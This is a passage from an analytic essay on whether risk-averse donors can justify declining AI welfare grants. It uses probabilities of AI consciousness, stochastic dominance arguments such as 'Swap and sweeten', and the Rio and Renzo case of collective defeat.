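A newer framework gives a much wider range. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by what they take it to depend on: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the self-maintenance of a living body, or the interaction between a body and its surroundings. It then calculates the probability that current language models are conscious for two imaginary experts who give these five options equal weight. The result is 39.7 percent for an optimist who accepts most of the evidence from behaviour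 and computation, and 0.5 percent for a sceptic who accepts only that the models can pass conversational tests.

Moving the weight between theories changed the optimist's figure almost as much. It rose to 79.3 percent when most weight was on behaviour and computation, and fell to 9.9 percent when most was on living bodies and their surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues chose these inputs to show how sensitive the answer is, and they warn against reading the results as an empirical range. Their framework takes some of its parameters from the earlier Digital Consciousness Model, and Muñoz Morán worked on both, so it is not an independent check on that model.

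IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness* reports that Anthropic's Claude produced estimates of 15 to 20 percent for its own chance of being conscious under various prompts. The donor has little reason to use this number, because a model trained on human writing can produce a plausible estimate whether or not it has any experience.

A low probability reduces the grant's score in two ways. Going from the optimist's 39.7 percent to the sceptic's 0.5 percent divides the grant's expected difference by 79. For the donor who answers 5 percent, it also lowers the discount factor from 0.61 to 0.058, so the score falls by a factor of more than 800. If she finds the two experts equally credible, she should average their probabilities to get about 20 percent, then apply the weighting function to that average.

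The estimate must also fit the systems the grant would affect. For work meant to shape the treatment of AI in 2050, the median forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey, 50 percent, is more relevant. But Birnbaum points out that more people will be involved by then and outcomes will be harder to predict, so work done now is less likely to make a difference.

### When sentience is not the main obstacle

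Animal welfare donors face a similar choice, and some prefer to help pigs or chickens because shrimp might not be sentient. Grilo (2026) argues in *Are you overestimating the importance of the probability of sentience?* that they are often looking at the wrong probability. The charity incubator Ambitious Impact estimates a 92.5 percent chance that pigs are sentient and a 43.3 percent chance that shrimp are. If everything else is equal, a donation to help pigs is therefore 2.14 times as likely to help its target animals as a donation to help shrimp.

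Other things usually aren't equal. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers machines that stun shrimp before slaughter. Each machine costs $55,000, so $1,000 raises the chance of one more machine by about 1.8 percentage points. Grilo compares this with Dansk Vegetarisk Forening, a Danish group that lobbies on food and farming policy. It raised $1.7 million in 2024, and he assumes that another $170,000 would give it a 10 percent chance of one more significant win, so $1,000 would add about 0.06 percentage points. A donation to the shrimp charity is therefore 31 times as likely to change an outcome, a ratio more than 14 times as large as the one favoring pigs over shrimp.

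He finds other large factors. A donation of $1,000 pays for more than a month of work at average incomes in Pakistan, but only about a sixth of a month in the United States. If organisations expand by a month of work at a time, the donation is about six times as likely to make a difference in Pakistan. Small organisations may have a similar advantage because they need less money to start something new.

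The factor of 31 depends on a guess about what $170,000 of lobbying can achieve. It also leaves out the size of the benefit, which still matters to a donor with difference-making risk aversion, and a national policy might help many more animals than one stunning machine. But even without an exact figure, a donor who rejects a shrimp project as too uncertain and then funds a long-shot campaign for pigs may have lowered her chance of helping anyone.

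It is less clear that this carries over to AI. Grilo's case depends on the published estimates for animals, and he suspects that other models could put the probability that shrimp are sentient anywhere from one in a million to nearly 100 percent. The estimates for AI already vary more than the published ones for animals. If an AI system has an 8 percent chance of being a welfare subject, choosing a human beneficiary instead makes success 12.5 times as likely, which is less than Grilo's factor of 31. At the sceptic's 0.5 percent, it makes success 200 times as likely, and then whether the systems are welfare subjects may well be the main obstacle.

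Grilo also doubts that people are put off much by low odds, since they often act on far worse ones. He calculates that driving 10 kilometres in Great Britain without a seatbelt has a one in 73 million chance of causing an extra death. The chance that shrimp are sentient is about 34 million times higher. The statistician Andrew Gelman estimated that a single vote could have up to a one in 3 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, if the voter lives in a small, evenly divided state and the national race is close. Shrimp sentience is 1.4 million times as likely as casting such a deciding vote.

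These comparisons put the probability of just one condition for helping shrimp, 43.3 percent, next to the full probability of preventing a death or deciding an election. Multiplying 43.3 percent by the 1.8 percent chance of tipping the result gives a fairer figure for the shrimp donation, 0.8 percent. That is still more than 20,000 times the chance of casting a decisive vote. Even the constructed AI grant's chance, 0.024 percent, is 720 times that of a decisive vote.

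Jim Buhler suggested in reply to Grilo that wearing a seatbelt may just be a habit that people don't question. He accepted that it would be inconsistent to favour chickens out of risk aversion and also vote to change the result, but he doubted that many people do both. He thought most would give up voting if they had to choose. Grilo disagreed about how many of them vote, and said that most people see voting as a duty to improve society. He also suspected that donors prefer chickens to shrimp mainly because the people around them do.

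Buhler pointed out that if people vote out of duty, voting is compatible with difference-making risk aversion. He seems right, so the voting example is weak evidence against the donor's preference. He also thought it more productive to examine the reason donors give than to guess at hidden motives. The comparison between the stunning machines and the Danish lobbyists does that, because it is about which gift best satisfies the wish to make a difference, taken at face value.

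### Comparing kinds of AI welfare work

When the donor compares two projects for the same AI systems, the chance that those systems are welfare subjects is usually the same for both, so her choice depends on the other four conditions.

Cheap company practices do well on several of them. Birnbaum's examples include letting models leave conversations and preserving a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A campaign for such a practice has to persuade only one company, and an early commitment may set a norm that others follow. The campaign is more likely to be needed at a company that has shown no interest in AI welfare than at Anthropic, which already assesses the welfare of its models.

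It is less certain that these practices would help. Researchers understand little about what would be good or bad for a model and don't know which thing would be the welfare subject. Chandaria and colleagues describe several candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has distinguished, including the model itself and a "thread" tied to the memory of one conversation. Preserving the weights might protect the model but do nothing for a thread. Letting a thread end an abusive conversation might spare it distress or cut short the only existence it has.

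Policy work could protect far more systems, but a small gift is much less likely to change the outcome. The case for doing it early relies on an argument by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, reported by Birnbaum, that factory farming may persist largely because it became entrenched before people thought seriously about whether it was right. Early rules for AI might last in the same way. But Birnbaum thinks public attitudes could change completely once AI takes people's jobs.

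Field-building means training people, running conferences and setting up organisations. Birnbaum thinks it largely inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the work it supports. Because the field is so small, a gift has a good chance of paying for something that would not otherwise exist, such as part of a fellowship. But an AI system benefits only if the fellow does useful work and someone acts on it. A donor who counts the fellowship itself as the difference she makes is ignoring these later steps.

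### When protecting AI systems is a mistake

The calculations so far assumed that an AI welfare project does nothing if the systems are not welfare subjects, but it could do harm. Chandaria and colleagues list several harms of wrongly treating AI systems as conscious, including diverting money and attention from humans and animals, and giving AI systems rights that rule out the monitoring and deceptive tests used to keep them safe. Hoel and Aguirre go further and argue that giving current systems legal personhood would be disastrous.

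These losses count as a negative difference, and they occur in the state the donor considers most likely. Suppose a foundation pays for a whole campaign for legal protection of systems that have a 10 percent chance of being welfare subjects. Whether or not they are, the campaign has a 15 percent chance of bringing about a law that would not otherwise have passed. If the systems are welfare subjects, the law has an 80 percent chance of doing 1,000,000 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing nothing. If they are not, the law wastes 20,000 units.

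| Result | Probability | Difference made |
|---|---|---|
| The law protects welfare subjects | 1.2% | 1,000,000 |
| No difference | 85.3% | 0 |
| The law protects systems that have no welfare | 13.5% | −20,000 |

The possible loss is a fiftieth of the possible gain, and the expected difference is 9,300 units. But the score is about −2,900 if the foundation answers 5 percent to the test question and about −470 if it answers 3 percent, so in either case it would rather do nothing. A foundation that answers 5 percent will reject the campaign whenever a mistaken law would waste more than about 5,600 units, while a risk-neutral foundation would accept a loss of up to about 89,000.

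A funder with this preference therefore has a strong reason to favour protections that do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. Letting a model end a conversation inconveniences a user, whereas granting models legal personhood could be much harder to undo.

The possibility of mistaken protection also helps to show whether a donor makes a difference by funding a study that provides good evidence that AI systems are not welfare subjects. The finding does not benefit the systems, because systems without welfare cannot benefit from anything. But it makes a positive difference if it leads people to spend money on something useful that they would otherwise have spent on protecting the systems. If nobody changes course, the donor has added to human knowledge but has not made the kind of difference that AI welfare work aims at.

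This makes research less of an all-or-nothing bet than other AI welfare work. Suppose a research project has a 5 percent chance of changing an important decision, whether or not the systems are welfare subjects. If there is a 10 percent chance that they are, the project has a 0.5 percent chance of gaining 1,000,000 units and a 4.5 percent chance of saving 20,000. The savings make up 15 percent of the expected difference, but for a donor who answers 5 percent, they raise the score by about two thirds, from 290 to 484.

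Real research may not do so well. If Chalmers is right that no available test can settle whether an AI system is conscious, a study is more likely to shift people's estimates slightly than to change a decision. A mistaken study could also do harm, whether it overstated or understated the chance of consciousness. Birnbaum adds that the problem may be too hard to solve in time for near-term systems. But he also argues that even if more capable AI later redoes such research, people would still need grounds to trust its answer, and they may need to have done much of the work themselves to have those grounds.

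### Changing a chance and changing nothing

Clatterbuck asks whether all the probabilities in such a chain are of the same kind. Work that lowers the risk of extinction changes an objective chance, one that exists regardless of what anyone knows. If a being is not sentient, helping it changes nothing.

Suppose a donor's gift lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, and the catastrophe would not have happened with or without the gift. She can still say that she made humanity safer. Another donor pays for better conditions for shrimp, and shrimp turn out to feel nothing. He can't say that he improved their prospects, because nothing could have gone well or badly for them. The 10 percent probability he assigned to shrimp being sentient described his own ignorance, and his gift did not change that probability.

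This matters to a donor who counts a better chance as an achievement in itself, as in the version of Duffy's model that gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. Such a donor could value the constructed $10,000 grant much more highly. If AI systems are welfare subjects, she can say that her gift improved their chance of better treatment even if the campaign failed. She then has a 10 percent chance of achieving something, and if she answers 5 percent, her discount factor is 0.29 instead of 0.011. She can't remove the remaining discount in this way, because present AI systems either are welfare subjects or are not.

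Some of the uncertainty about future systems may involve real chance, because companies have not yet decided what to build, and on some theories a robot or a brain-like chip would be a better candidate for consciousness than today's language models. But whether a given design would be conscious is not a matter of chance, however little anyone knows about it.

The contrast with extinction is also weaker than it seems. An asteroid's current course may already determine whether it will hit the Earth in 20 years. If it is going to miss, a donor who pays to deflect it changes no more than a donor who helps a shrimp that can't feel, although most people would say the first donor reduced extinction risk.

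## Testing the preference against stochastic dominance

The discount factors calculated so far show how much an attitude to risk can lower the value of an AI welfare grant, but not whether someone who wants the world to be better could have that attitude. Greaves and colleagues test this with two dominance principles, which identify cases where one option is clearly better for the world than another, even though nobody knows how either will turn out.

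### Statewise and stochastic dominance

Option B statewise dominates option A if B's outcome is at least as good as A's in every state of the world, and better in at least one state that could occur. An outcome here includes everything that happens in the world, even what the agent had no part in.

Option B stochastically dominates option A if B is at least as likely as A to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. If P(B ≥ v) is the probability that B's outcome is at least as good as v, then

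P(B ≥ v) ≥ P(A ≥ v) for every v, and P(B ≥ v) > P(A ≥ v) for at least one v.

An option that statewise dominates another also stochastically dominates it, but the reverse doesn't hold. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket doesn't statewise dominate the Heads ticket, because it pays less on heads. But each ticket has a 50 percent chance of paying at least $1, and only the Tails ticket can pay $2, so the Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket.

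A benevolent agent, as Greaves and colleagues use the term, prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. She must respect statewise dominance, because choosing a statewise dominated option might make the world worse and could not make it better. A donor with difference-making risk aversion respects statewise dominance when she acts alone. In each state she subtracts the same baseline from both options, so the option with the better outcome also makes the better difference. Several such donors can still violate statewise dominance together.

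Stochastic dominance takes more argument than statewise dominance, but Tarsney points out that we can often turn the first into the second by reshuffling outcomes among equally likely states. Suppose the Tails ticket paid its $2 on heads instead. It would then pay more than the Heads ticket on heads and the same on tails, so it would statewise dominate the Heads ticket. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the change doesn't affect the buyer's chance of getting the $2, and she has no reason to care which side of the coin brings her the money. So if she should prefer the reshuffled ticket to the Heads ticket, she should also prefer the original Tails ticket to the Heads ticket.

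Tarsney also argues that there is no reason to choose a dominated option over the one that dominates it. For any level of goodness, the dominating option gives the agent at least as good a chance of reaching that level, whether she hopes to reach it or fears falling below it.

Few decision theorists dispute the requirement. Standard expected utility theory satisfies it, as does Buchak's theory when applied to total outcomes, so risk aversion is compatible with stochastic dominance. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, allowed violations, and Tarsney says this was largely why a newer version replaced it.

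*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) addresses a live dispute about agents who can't rank some outcomes against each other. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two boxes holds which of two prizes, and the agent can't say that either prize is better or that they are equally good. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances of each prize plus a dollar, so by the reasoning above she should take it. Yet however the coin landed, she may have no preference between the contents of the two boxes, because a dollar is too little to settle how the prizes compare.

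This could matter to someone who thinks the welfare of AI systems and humans cannot be compared at all. It doesn't help the donor choosing between cataract operations and AI welfare, because she must have measured both on one scale to estimate that the AI project does at least as much good on average.

### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues call their test case "Swap and sweeten". A fair coin is tossed. If the agent does nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is a positive bonus. Option C is B without the bonus.

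| Goodness of the outcome | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 |

A and C each give the world an even chance of ending at 10 or 20. C swaps A's results for heads and tails, so a benevolent agent should be indifferent between them. B adds x to C's result on tails, so B statewise dominates C. The agent should therefore prefer B to A for any positive x.

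The donor who cares about her own difference subtracts the baseline first.

| Difference made | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 20 + x |

If x were zero, both options would make an average difference of 10, but A would make that difference for certain, so anyone with difference-making risk aversion would strictly prefer A. As long as their preferences don't jump when goodness changes slightly, they will still prefer A when x is a little above zero, even though A is then stochastically dominated. This argument works for any of the risk aversion formulas described earlier.

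The bonus needed to make her switch depends on how risk-averse she is. If she values a difference d at √d, A scores √10 and B scores half of √(20 + x), so A scores higher as long as x is below 20. The weighting function m(p) = p² gives the same limit, because B then scores 0.25 × (20 + x), against 10 for A. In a footnote to their 2022 working paper, Greaves and colleagues put the limit for square roots at 2.5, which appears to be a mistake.

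With the correct limit, the conflict with benevolence is more serious. At x = 19, a donor who uses p² prefers an even chance that the world ends up at 10 or 20 to an even chance that it ends up at 10 or 39. Donors with milder attitudes give up less. Someone who answers 5 percent to the earlier question about saving 1,000 people chooses A when x is below about 9, and someone who answers 3 percent does so when x is below about 4.9. Above these limits, both choose B, as a benevolent agent would.

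The conflict comes from how the donor treats the zero in the second table. If she chooses B and the coin lands heads, she makes no difference, which she counts as the bad result. But when the coin lands heads, the world is already at 10 without her. B fails to help only where help is less needed, and someone who cared about the whole outcome would take that into account.

Greaves and colleagues note that the donor does respect stochastic dominance if we apply it to the differences she makes instead of to the goodness of the world. This doesn't defend her benevolence, because it only shows that she wants to make larger differences. The conflict doesn't arise for a donor who maximises the expected difference she makes. She will choose B, since its average difference is 10 + x/2.

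### The same test with an AI welfare gift

Heads and tails can stand for whether AI systems are welfare subjects. In this constructed case, AI systems are suffering with probability p, which makes the world worse by L. Otherwise there is no AI welfare to protect. A safe gift, such as one to a health charity, adds value s in both states. A gift to AI welfare adds b if the systems are suffering and nothing otherwise. p, L, s and b are all positive.

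| Goodness of the outcome | AI systems are suffering (p) | They are not welfare subjects (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −L | 0 |
| Safe gift | s − L | s |
| AI gift | b − L | 0 |

The AI gift stochastically dominates the safe gift only if three conditions hold:

- **p is at least 1/2, so AI suffering is at least as likely as not.** The safe gift brings the world up to s with probability 1 − p. The AI gift can do so only if the systems are suffering, so p must be at least 1 − p.
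- **b is at least L + s.** When the systems are suffering, the AI gift has to make up for the whole loss and then add at least s. Otherwise the world never reaches s with the AI gift.
- **L is at least s.** With the AI gift, the world ends at 0 if the systems are not welfare subjects. This must be no worse than s − L, the worst result of the safe gift.

If all three hold with equality, the two gifts offer identical chances, so neither dominates. If any of the three is exceeded, the AI gift dominates. Swap and sweeten is the special case where p is 1/2, L and s are both 10, and b is 20 + x.

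Suppose p is 1/2, L is 15, s is 10 and b is 28. With the safe gift, the world has an even chance of ending at −5 or 10. With the AI gift, it has an even chance of ending at 0 or 13. The AI gift stochastically dominates the safe one, so it is better for the world by a standard almost everyone accepts. But a donor who answers 5 percent gives a 50 percent chance a weight of about 0.34, so she scores the AI gift at 9.6 and takes the safe gift, which scores 10.

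Nothing similar happens when AI suffering is unlikely. The table below shows the chance that the world reaches each level of goodness when p is 1/2 and when p is 10 percent, with L at 100, s at 10 and b at 150.

| Level reached | Safe gift, p = 50% | AI gift, p = 50% | Safe gift, p = 10% | AI gift, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least −90 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 0 | 50% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
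| At least 10 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| At least 50 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

At 50 percent, the AI gift dominates because it is at least as likely as the safe gift to bring the world to any given level or higher. At 10 percent, the AI gift is more likely to keep the world from falling to −90 and is the only gift that can bring it to 50, but the safe gift is nine times as likely to bring it to at least 10. Neither gift dominates, even though the AI gift has the higher expected difference, 15 against 10. The donor who answers 5 percent scores the AI gift at about 4.4 and refuses it, and stochastic dominance doesn't rule out this choice.

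With the same numbers, a donor can often avoid the dominated option when p is 1/2. If she uses p², she values the AI gift at 37.5 and prefers it to the safe 10. She would choose the safe gift only if she gave a 50 percent chance a weight below 1/15. With a power function, such a donor would answer about 31 percent to the test question. The objection is strongest when the AI gift is only modestly better.

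Clatterbuck's shrimp example has the same structure as the 10 percent case. The shrimp project is certain to bring the world to 10,000 units, which the human project is not, but only the human project can bring it to 50,000. So a donor who chooses the human project at these odds has not chosen a dominated option.

Real AI welfare gifts are even further from meeting the conditions. b would have to exceed L, the badness of all the suffering of AI systems. A $10,000 gift might slightly improve how one company treats its models, but it could hardly undo every harm to every system. The case also depends on the AI gift being sure to work if the systems are suffering. If it could fail when they are, the outcome could be as bad as −L, whereas the safe gift guarantees at least s − L. The AI gift then doesn't dominate, however high p is and however much good the gift might do.

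The AI gift also doesn't stochastically dominate the safe gift if AI systems would be flourishing instead of suffering, as Caviola and Saad's respondents were slightly more inclined to expect. In that case, the AI gift's worst result is a world with a value of 0, while the safe gift guarantees a value of at least s.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

The constructed case treats everything except AI suffering as known, so the world's total value can take only a few exact levels. In reality, nobody knows how much good or bad the world contains, and this uncertainty could bring the objection back. Tarsney proves that if the background uncertainty is independent of the choice and wide enough, and extreme values are not too improbable, the option with the higher expected value will stochastically dominate the other, even if it would not do so without that uncertainty.

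Tarsney explains how this can happen using an imaginary man called Methuselah, the only sentient being there will ever be. Methuselah must choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10 percent chance of 1,500 years. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. Now suppose that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, often thousands of them. The first option no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 happy years, since the box may take away far more, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. An impartial donor is in a similar position if uncertainty about the rest of the universe has the same effect as the box.

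The spread doesn't have to be enormous. In the constructed case with a 10 percent chance of AI suffering, suppose the value of everything else follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails. The AI gift then dominates the safe one if the middle half of that distribution spans more than about 103 units. Tarsney thinks the middle half of our actual uncertainty spans the value of at least a billion human lives, because we know so little about how many beings with welfare there are, on Earth or elsewhere, and whether their lives are good.

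The requirement is looser for long shots. If one option saves s lives for certain and another has a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit, the second can't dominate the first when its chance of success is below roughly s divided by the spread. For 10 lives and a spread of a billion, that limit is about one in 100 million. Evie's chance of preventing extinction, one in a trillion trillion, is far below the limit, so Tarsney's result probably doesn't rule out her funding health. The constructed $10,000 AI welfare grant has a 0.024 percent chance of making a difference, which is well above the limit. If the result applied in full and the grant had clearly higher expected value, a donor who turned it down would usually be choosing a dominated option.

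But the background has to be independent of what the gifts achieve, and this is doubtful for AI welfare. Whether AI systems can suffer, and so whether the AI gift does any good, depends on what consciousness requires. The answer also affects how much welfare there is elsewhere. If the right kind of computation is enough, there may be vastly more minds in the universe than if consciousness needs a living body.

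The constructed case shows how much independence is needed. The AI gift adds 140 more units than the safe gift if AI systems are suffering, which has a 10 percent chance, and 10 fewer if they are not welfare subjects, which has a 90 percent chance. Weighted by probability, that is a gain of 14 and a loss of 9. When the background is wide and smooth, the AI gift dominates only if every level of background value is at least 9/14 (about 0.64) times as likely in the first state as in the second. Suppose the value of the rest of the world has the same centre in both states but is spread over twice as wide a range in the first. Levels near the centre are then only half as likely in that state, so the AI gift no longer dominates.

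A more valuable AI gift can still dominate when the connection is stronger. If b were 1,500 instead of 150, the required ratio would fall from 0.64 to 0.06. Some of the background is also unrelated to theories of consciousness, including the size of the universe and whether human lives will go well in the far future. So Tarsney's result counts most strongly against turning down an AI gift with a very large advantage in expected value. When the advantage is small, the shared uncertainty about consciousness could easily prevent dominance.

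### What the objection proves

Swap and sweeten shows that difference-making risk aversion, taken as a whole, is not benevolence. A benevolent person's preferences must follow what is better for the world in every choice, including imaginary ones, so one clear failure is enough to show that a preference is not benevolent. In the abstract of the 2024 version of the paper, Greaves and colleagues draw the cautious general conclusion that thinking in terms of difference-making is not strictly inconsistent with benevolence, but that benevolent people have to avoid its pitfalls.

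A benevolent person could still make some of the donor's choices. As Tarsney notes, if one option doesn't stochastically dominate another, someone who always thinks more goodness is better and satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility could choose the second. In the case with a 10 percent chance of AI suffering, such a person might care a great deal about whether the world reaches 10 instead of 0, but very little about differences outside that range. She would choose the safe gift because it has a 90 percent chance of getting the world to 10.

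The donor doesn't have those strange priorities. She looks only at the difference her gift makes, which is 10 for certain with the safe gift and either 150 or nothing with the AI gift. These figures are the same whether L is 1 or 1,000,000, so the amount of suffering in the world affects her reasoning only through what her gift can do about it. Her reason also stays the same as the odds rise. In the example with an L of 15 and a b of 28, the donor who answers 5 percent refuses the AI gift at 10, 30 and 50 percent, always because it might achieve nothing. At 50 percent, the gift she chooses is stochastically dominated. If she isn't acting out of concern for the world at 50 percent, it is hard to see why the same reason would show such concern at 10 percent.

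She might add a rule never to choose a stochastically dominated option, and use her preference only among the remaining options. This would at least protect someone who treats the preference as a rule of thumb. But the rule fits badly with the preference. In Swap and sweeten, a donor who uses p² needs a bonus of 20 before she prefers B. Under the new rule, she must choose B even if the bonus is a millionth of a unit, although she would strictly prefer A without the bonus.

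The rule can also make her preferences cyclical. This constructed extension of Swap and sweeten sets the bonus to 1 and adds an option, D. The scores use p².

| | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 5.25 |
| D | 22 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 6.75 |

The donor's scores lead her to prefer A to D and D to B, and dominance doesn't affect either comparison. But B stochastically dominates A, so her new rule makes her prefer B to A. If all three are available, she rules out A and then picks D, which has the lowest expected value. She would pick A over D if B were unavailable. Measuring each option against its rival instead of against doing nothing would not solve this. Greaves and colleagues say this method avoids the original problems but also leads to circular preferences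 if the agent is risk averse.

The donor therefore can't claim that she turns down AI welfare because she wants what is best for the world. The objection doesn't show that giving to AI welfare would have been better. At a 10 percent chance of AI suffering, a benevolent person with some other attitude could also refuse. But to defend her own refusal as benevolent, the donor has to adopt that attitude and accept what it implies for other choices.

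### Attitudes to outcomes that could support a refusal

Outcome risk aversion is the nearest alternative, though its effect again depends on how AI systems would be faring. If they would be flourishing, the state in which they are welfare subjects is both the best state for the world and the state in which the AI gift makes a difference. A donor who applies her weighting function to the total outcome compares m(p) × b for the AI gift with s for the safe gift, the same scores she would get by applying it to the differences. In this simple case, she can keep the whole discount on the AI gift while respecting stochastic dominance.

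If AI systems would be suffering, her attitude favors the AI gift instead. For any realistic gift, b is smaller than L, so the state in which AI systems are welfare subjects is the worst one. Its decision weight is 1 − m(1 − p), which is larger than p. With a 10 percent chance of AI suffering, a donor who answers 5 percent counts the AI gift at about 15 percent of b. If she applied the same function to the difference she makes, she would count it at 2.9 percent.

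*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses several other ways to stop small probabilities of enormous value from dominating a decision. One is a bounded value function, which limits how much any outcome can count. A donor with such a function could hold that a trillion flourishing AI systems are not much better than a billion, which directly weakens the argument from numbers. But the limit applies to the total value of the world, whoever is in it, so if the world is already close to the limit, more help for humans also adds very little.

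Baker also considers knowledge-first decision theory, which ties rational choice to what the agent knows. If a donor knew that present AI systems had no welfare, she could leave the possibility out of her decision. This would justify ignoring AI welfare work on those systems rather than just discounting it. But few people can claim that confidence while experts disagree so widely about what consciousness depends on.

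Some people ignore very small probabilities. Greaves and colleagues point out that Evie can't defend her choice this way if she applies the rule to outcomes, because although her gift has only a tiny chance of preventing human extinction, the chance of extinction itself is not tiny. An AI welfare donor is usually in the same position. The 0.024 percent chance that the constructed grant makes a difference may seem small enough to ignore, but the 10 percent chance that AI systems are welfare subjects doesn't. She could ignore that second chance only if she thought it was tiny too, and then she would hardly need a special attitude to risk to justify giving elsewhere.

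## What happens when many donors share the preference

A donor with difference-making risk aversion, acting alone, never picks an option that is certain to leave the world worse than another option she had, but two such donors choosing separately can together produce a result that is certain to be worse than another they could have produced. This is called collective defeat, and it is the other main reason Greaves and colleagues give for doubting that the preference is benevolent.

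### Rio and Renzo

Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between two ways of saving lives. Safe saves two lives for certain but also does a small harm, as bad as losing x lives. Risky has an even chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects always have opposite results, as if one coin toss decided both, so if Rio's saves four people, Renzo's saves nobody.

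| Lives saved in total | Heads (Rio's Risky works) | Tails (Renzo's Risky works) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 4 − 2x | 4 − 2x |
| Rio Safe, Renzo Risky | 2 − x | 6 − x |
| Rio Risky, Renzo Safe | 6 − x | 2 − x |
| Both choose Risky | 4 | 4 |

(The 2022 working paper has 44 − 2x for the case where both choose Safe, a misprint for 4 − 2x.)

Renzo's choice doesn't affect how many lives Rio adds. Rio adds 2 − x with Safe, and either 0 or 4 with Risky. Risky is better on average, but if x is small enough, a donor with difference-making risk aversion prefers Safe. Renzo reasons the same way. Together they save 4 − 2x lives, although they would certainly have saved 4 if both had chosen Risky.

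With the weighting function p², Risky scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, so each donor chooses Safe whenever x is below 1, and the pair can lose almost two of the four lives. If both donors answer 5 percent to the earlier question about saving 1,000 people, they choose Safe when x is below about 0.62. If they answer 3 percent, the limit is about 0.39.

In a talk on her work with colleagues, Hilary Greaves uses a simpler version, in which Safe saves two lives with no side effect and Risky saves five or none. Two Safe choices save four people in total, while two Risky choices save five. A donor who answers 5 percent scores Risky at 1.72 and chooses Safe. A donor who answers 3 percent scores Risky at 2.01 and narrowly prefers it, so mild risk aversion doesn't always lead to the worse result.

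Rio and Renzo could avoid the loss if each could split his money between the two risky projects. Each would then save two lives for certain, which is more than 2 − x. The example therefore works only if something prevents splitting, such as projects that require a donor's whole gift.

A binding agreement would also work. If Rio's signature commits both men to Risky, and Renzo would otherwise choose Safe, then signing raises the total from the 2 − x lives Renzo would save alone to 4, so Rio can count 2 + x lives as the difference he makes. A non-binding promise is not enough, because once Renzo has committed to Risky, Rio would rather switch back to Safe.

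### Why the preferences get the blame

People with good motives can also fail to coordinate. Greaves and colleagues give several examples about meeting for lunch. Douglas and Gustav go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other will go. Malin and Jill both prefer curry but meet for pizza because each correctly expects the other to go to the pizza place. Thomas and Lél disagree about which of them would cause great happiness and which would cause great suffering by going to the pizza place alone, so they end up with a result that both consider worse than another they could have had.

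To separate these failures from Rio and Renzo's, Greaves and colleagues define strong collective defeat. The definition uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would prefer to change their own choice, given what the others are doing. A set of agents' preferences exhibits strong collective defeat if there is some decision problem in which

- the agents agree on the probabilities of the states of the world, and
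- for every Nash equilibrium, some other combination of choices statewise dominates it in terms of goodness.

Rio and Renzo meet this definition. Safe is better for each of them whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose Safe. But the world is certainly better if both choose Risky. Malin and Jill don't meet the definition, because meeting for curry is also an equilibrium, and a phone call would be enough for them to reach it.

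Agents who maximise expected utility, and who share both their probabilities and their utility function, can't suffer strong collective defeat. The proof is short:

1. Because they share probabilities and utilities, they all assign the same expected utility to any combination of choices.
2. Take the combination with the highest expected utility. If one agent changed her part, the result would be another combination, which can't have a higher expected utility. Nobody wants to change, so this is a Nash equilibrium.
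3. No other combination statewise dominates it, because a combination that did would have a higher expected utility.

The proof doesn't apply to Rio and Renzo, even if they have exactly the same attitude to risk, because they don't share a utility function. Rio's utility depends on the lives Rio saves, and Renzo's on the lives Renzo saves.

If Renzo and Rio were instead averse to risk in the total number of lives saved, they might still both choose Safe, because each could expect the other to. But both choosing Risky would also be an equilibrium, since if Renzo chooses Risky, Rio can guarantee a total of four lives by doing the same. Like Malin and Jill, they would only need to talk to each other to coordinate.

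Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion is not truly benevolent because it exhibits strong collective defeat, which truly benevolent preferences cannot do. The Rio and Renzo case establishes that difference-making risk aversion exhibits such defeat. The claim that truly benevolent preferences cannot is harder to defend, and they acknowledge that their definition might look designed to exempt ordinary benevolence. They reply that in each lunch example something other than preferences is at fault, such as a false belief or a missing phone. Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs and agree about the odds, so only their preferences can be at fault.

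This argument is mostly convincing, though a defender of the preference could also blame the donors' inability to make binding agreements. A critic could reply that two donors who simply wanted to save the most lives wouldn't need such an agreement.

Another of Greaves and colleagues' own examples is more awkward. Hong and Liu both care only about the total number of lives saved, but Hong is risk averse and Liu is risk neutral. The payoffs are set so that each does better by choosing option B whatever the other does, although they would certainly save more lives if both chose A. This is strong collective defeat, yet neither person has difference-making preferences. Greaves and colleagues suggest that benevolence may require a particular degree of risk aversion, so that at least one of the pair is not truly benevolent. Alternatively, the definition could exclude failures caused by differences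 in risk aversion.

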